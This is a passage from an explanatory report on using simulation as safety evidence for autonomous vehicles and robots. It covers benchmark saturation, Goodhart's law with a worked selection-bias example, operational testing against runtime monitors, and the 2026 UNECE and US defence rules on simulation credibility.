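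As researchers learn how hard a problem is, they also tend to get better at solving it, which leaves less room to scale. Researchers have worked on ACAS Xu since 2017, so they know how hard it is, and three tools can now solve all of it. Organisers can delay this by choosing a problem they can make harder, for example by adding vehicles or widening the range of weather.

A robotics competition described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* balances these criteria fairly well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs it in a simulated warehouse, where teams program robots to collect and assemble parts. Researchers added a monitor that checks whether a robot hanging from a gantry keeps its distance from a human worker, using limits derived from safety standards for collaborative robots. The problem is open to outsiders, the safety requirement is numerical, and a robot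 that stands still to keep its distance would fail the competition task. However, the simulated human may not behave like a real worker who is tired.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Part of the effect needs no bad intentions. Suppose a team trains 100 policies whose real success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The simulator adds an independent error to each policy's score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest simulated score will be about 88%. The expected real success rate of that policy is

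$$E[R \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(S - \mu) = 60 + \frac{25}{125}\,(88 - 60) \approx 66\%$$

where $S$ is the simulated score, $\mu$ the average, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_E$ the two standard deviations. The winning policy is slightly better than average, but most of its lead is error. Running it again in the same simulator exposes the error if it was chance, but not if the simulator consistently scores that policy too high.

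The gap grows when developers or training algorithms can adapt to the error. The navigation policies that learned to slide along walls adapted without anyone intending it. Developers can also adapt deliberately, by tuning a tool to a public benchmark or choosing a weak baseline.

Benchmarks for other kinds of AI have similar problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in the definitions, tasks and scoring that undermined claims based on those benchmarks. SobolBox's high ACAS Xu score is a similar case, since most readers would take it to measure proof.

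Regulators can guard against systems tuned to a test by varying the test. A UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation covers driver-assistance systems that can steer and brake while a human remains responsible. In one of its basic tests, a dummy pedestrian crosses the road at right angles at 5 kilometres per hour, timed so that a car that didn't brake would hit it within 20 centimetres of the car's centreline. A manufacturer could tune a system to that exact event, so the extended test changes the pedestrian's size, speed and angle, and the system must not change its control strategy unreasonably. The authority also chooses the route and time of day for the tests on public roads.

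### Operational testing, or models with monitors

An operational test puts the finished system into realistic use, with the people who will operate it. Some engineers hold that only such tests can justify deployment. Their best argument starts from a simple inequality. Let $F_R$ mean that the real vehicle fails in a run, and $F_S$ that the simulator predicts a failure in the same run. Then

$$P(F_R) \le P(F_S) + P(F_R \text{ and not } F_S)$$

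Simulated runs can make the first term on the right very small, but only real runs can measure the second, the rate at which the simulator misses real failures. As with the paired robot trials, simulation therefore cannot support a stronger claim about rare failures than the real runs alone would. Engineers who overlook a hazard when they train a network may also leave it out of the simulator, so the network and the simulator can both be wrong about the same hazard.

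This argument is correct as far as it goes, but its standard is too strict. Nobody could ever approve a driverless car under it, as Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures show. Even the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) was less strict. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016) called simulation an important element of some evaluations, such as those of systems designed for heavily defended areas.

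The opposing view is that proxies, models and runtime monitors together can replace most operational tests. Its supporters don't need the model to be right everywhere. They need the vehicle to notice when the model's assumptions fail, and to respond safely. If $A$ means that all the assumptions hold, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm and } A) + P(\text{not } A)\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A)$$

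A formal proof can reduce the first term to zero. For the second, the team makes 300 ordinary trips and finds that no assumption fails, which gives an upper bound of 1% on $P(\text{not } A)$. It then makes 300 trips on which testers deliberately break an assumption, for example by wetting the road or covering the camera. If the monitor and the fallback prevent harm every time, the bound on $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A)$ is also 1%. Multiplying the two gives a harm rate below one in 10,000. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 trips without harm, or fifty times as many. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.)

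The saving is real only if staged failures resemble natural ones in kind and frequency. A covered camera is easy to stage and detect. But before Fremont and colleagues' study, probably nobody would have listed "the aircraft's shadow does not enter the picture" as an assumption, so testers would not have staged a violation of it and no monitor would have watched for one specifically. The dispute is therefore mainly about how complete the list of assumptions is.

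*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives the car under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. The reasoning combines engineering risk analysis with Bayesian statistics and planned experiments. The approval shows that an authority will accept such an argument for a car with a human driver available, which is an easier case than an undersea vehicle on its own.

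The case for models and monitors is stronger for systems with narrow conditions that engineers can list and stage, but real trials are still important. A team that can run 100 of them will probably learn more by looking for missing assumptions in new places, seasons and lighting than by repeating a familiar course to get a lower statistical bound.

### Official rules for simulation as evidence

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which belong to separate international agreements. Simulation is required but not sufficient under the Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, write a safety case and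 monitor their vehicles after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The rules set few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March 2026, explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, notes that the draft prescribes no level of simulation fidelity and that simulation quality should be in proportion to the risk. Manufacturers must also estimate numerical errors and explain discrepancies between simulated and real results, he writes. London works for a company that sells driving simulators, so he has an interest in presenting simulation as essential. A proposal submitted two weeks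 before the vote is consistent with his account, however. It includes a new paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (listed by GlobalAutoRegs).

UNECE's driver-assistance regulation has a more detailed annex on when to trust a simulation. It names five properties to examine:

- **capability**, or what the simulation can do and with what risks
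- **accuracy**, or how well it reproduces the target data
- **correctness**, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- **usability**, including the training of the people who run it
- **fitness for purpose**, or how well it suits the system under test.

The manufacturer should also justify the tolerated difference between simulation and reality for each test objective. A ten-centimetre error in stopping distance matters little if the car has to stop a metre from an obstacle, but a great deal if it has to stop 15 centimetres from a loading dock. The scenarios used to check the simulator should also give confidence that it works in scenarios nobody checked, which is Kane's generalisation step. UNECE does not say how many scenarios that takes, and words most of the annex as recommendations. Scrutiny should increase with the severity of a possible error and the simulation's influence on the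 final system.

Much of the detail for driverless vehicles was still open in mid-2026. Guidance on interpreting the new rules was in draft, with submission planned for September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A separate UN workshop in May discussed extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, but participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)). Each signatory of the relevant agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the technical regulation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A country that finds it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

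For US weapons, the governing text is the Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced DOT&E's memos of 2002 and 2016. Verification here means checking that the simulation does what its designers specified. Validation means checking that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. The department then published a general guide for testers, the *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025).

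Older DOT&E guidance on accreditation required the military's test agencies to make their own assessment of a simulation for each intended use, even if somebody had already approved it for another. They also had to validate the whole simulated system as well as its parts. For example, a camera model and a tyre model may each match laboratory measurements, but the combined simulator will still be wrong about emergency braking if it leaves out the camera's tilt.
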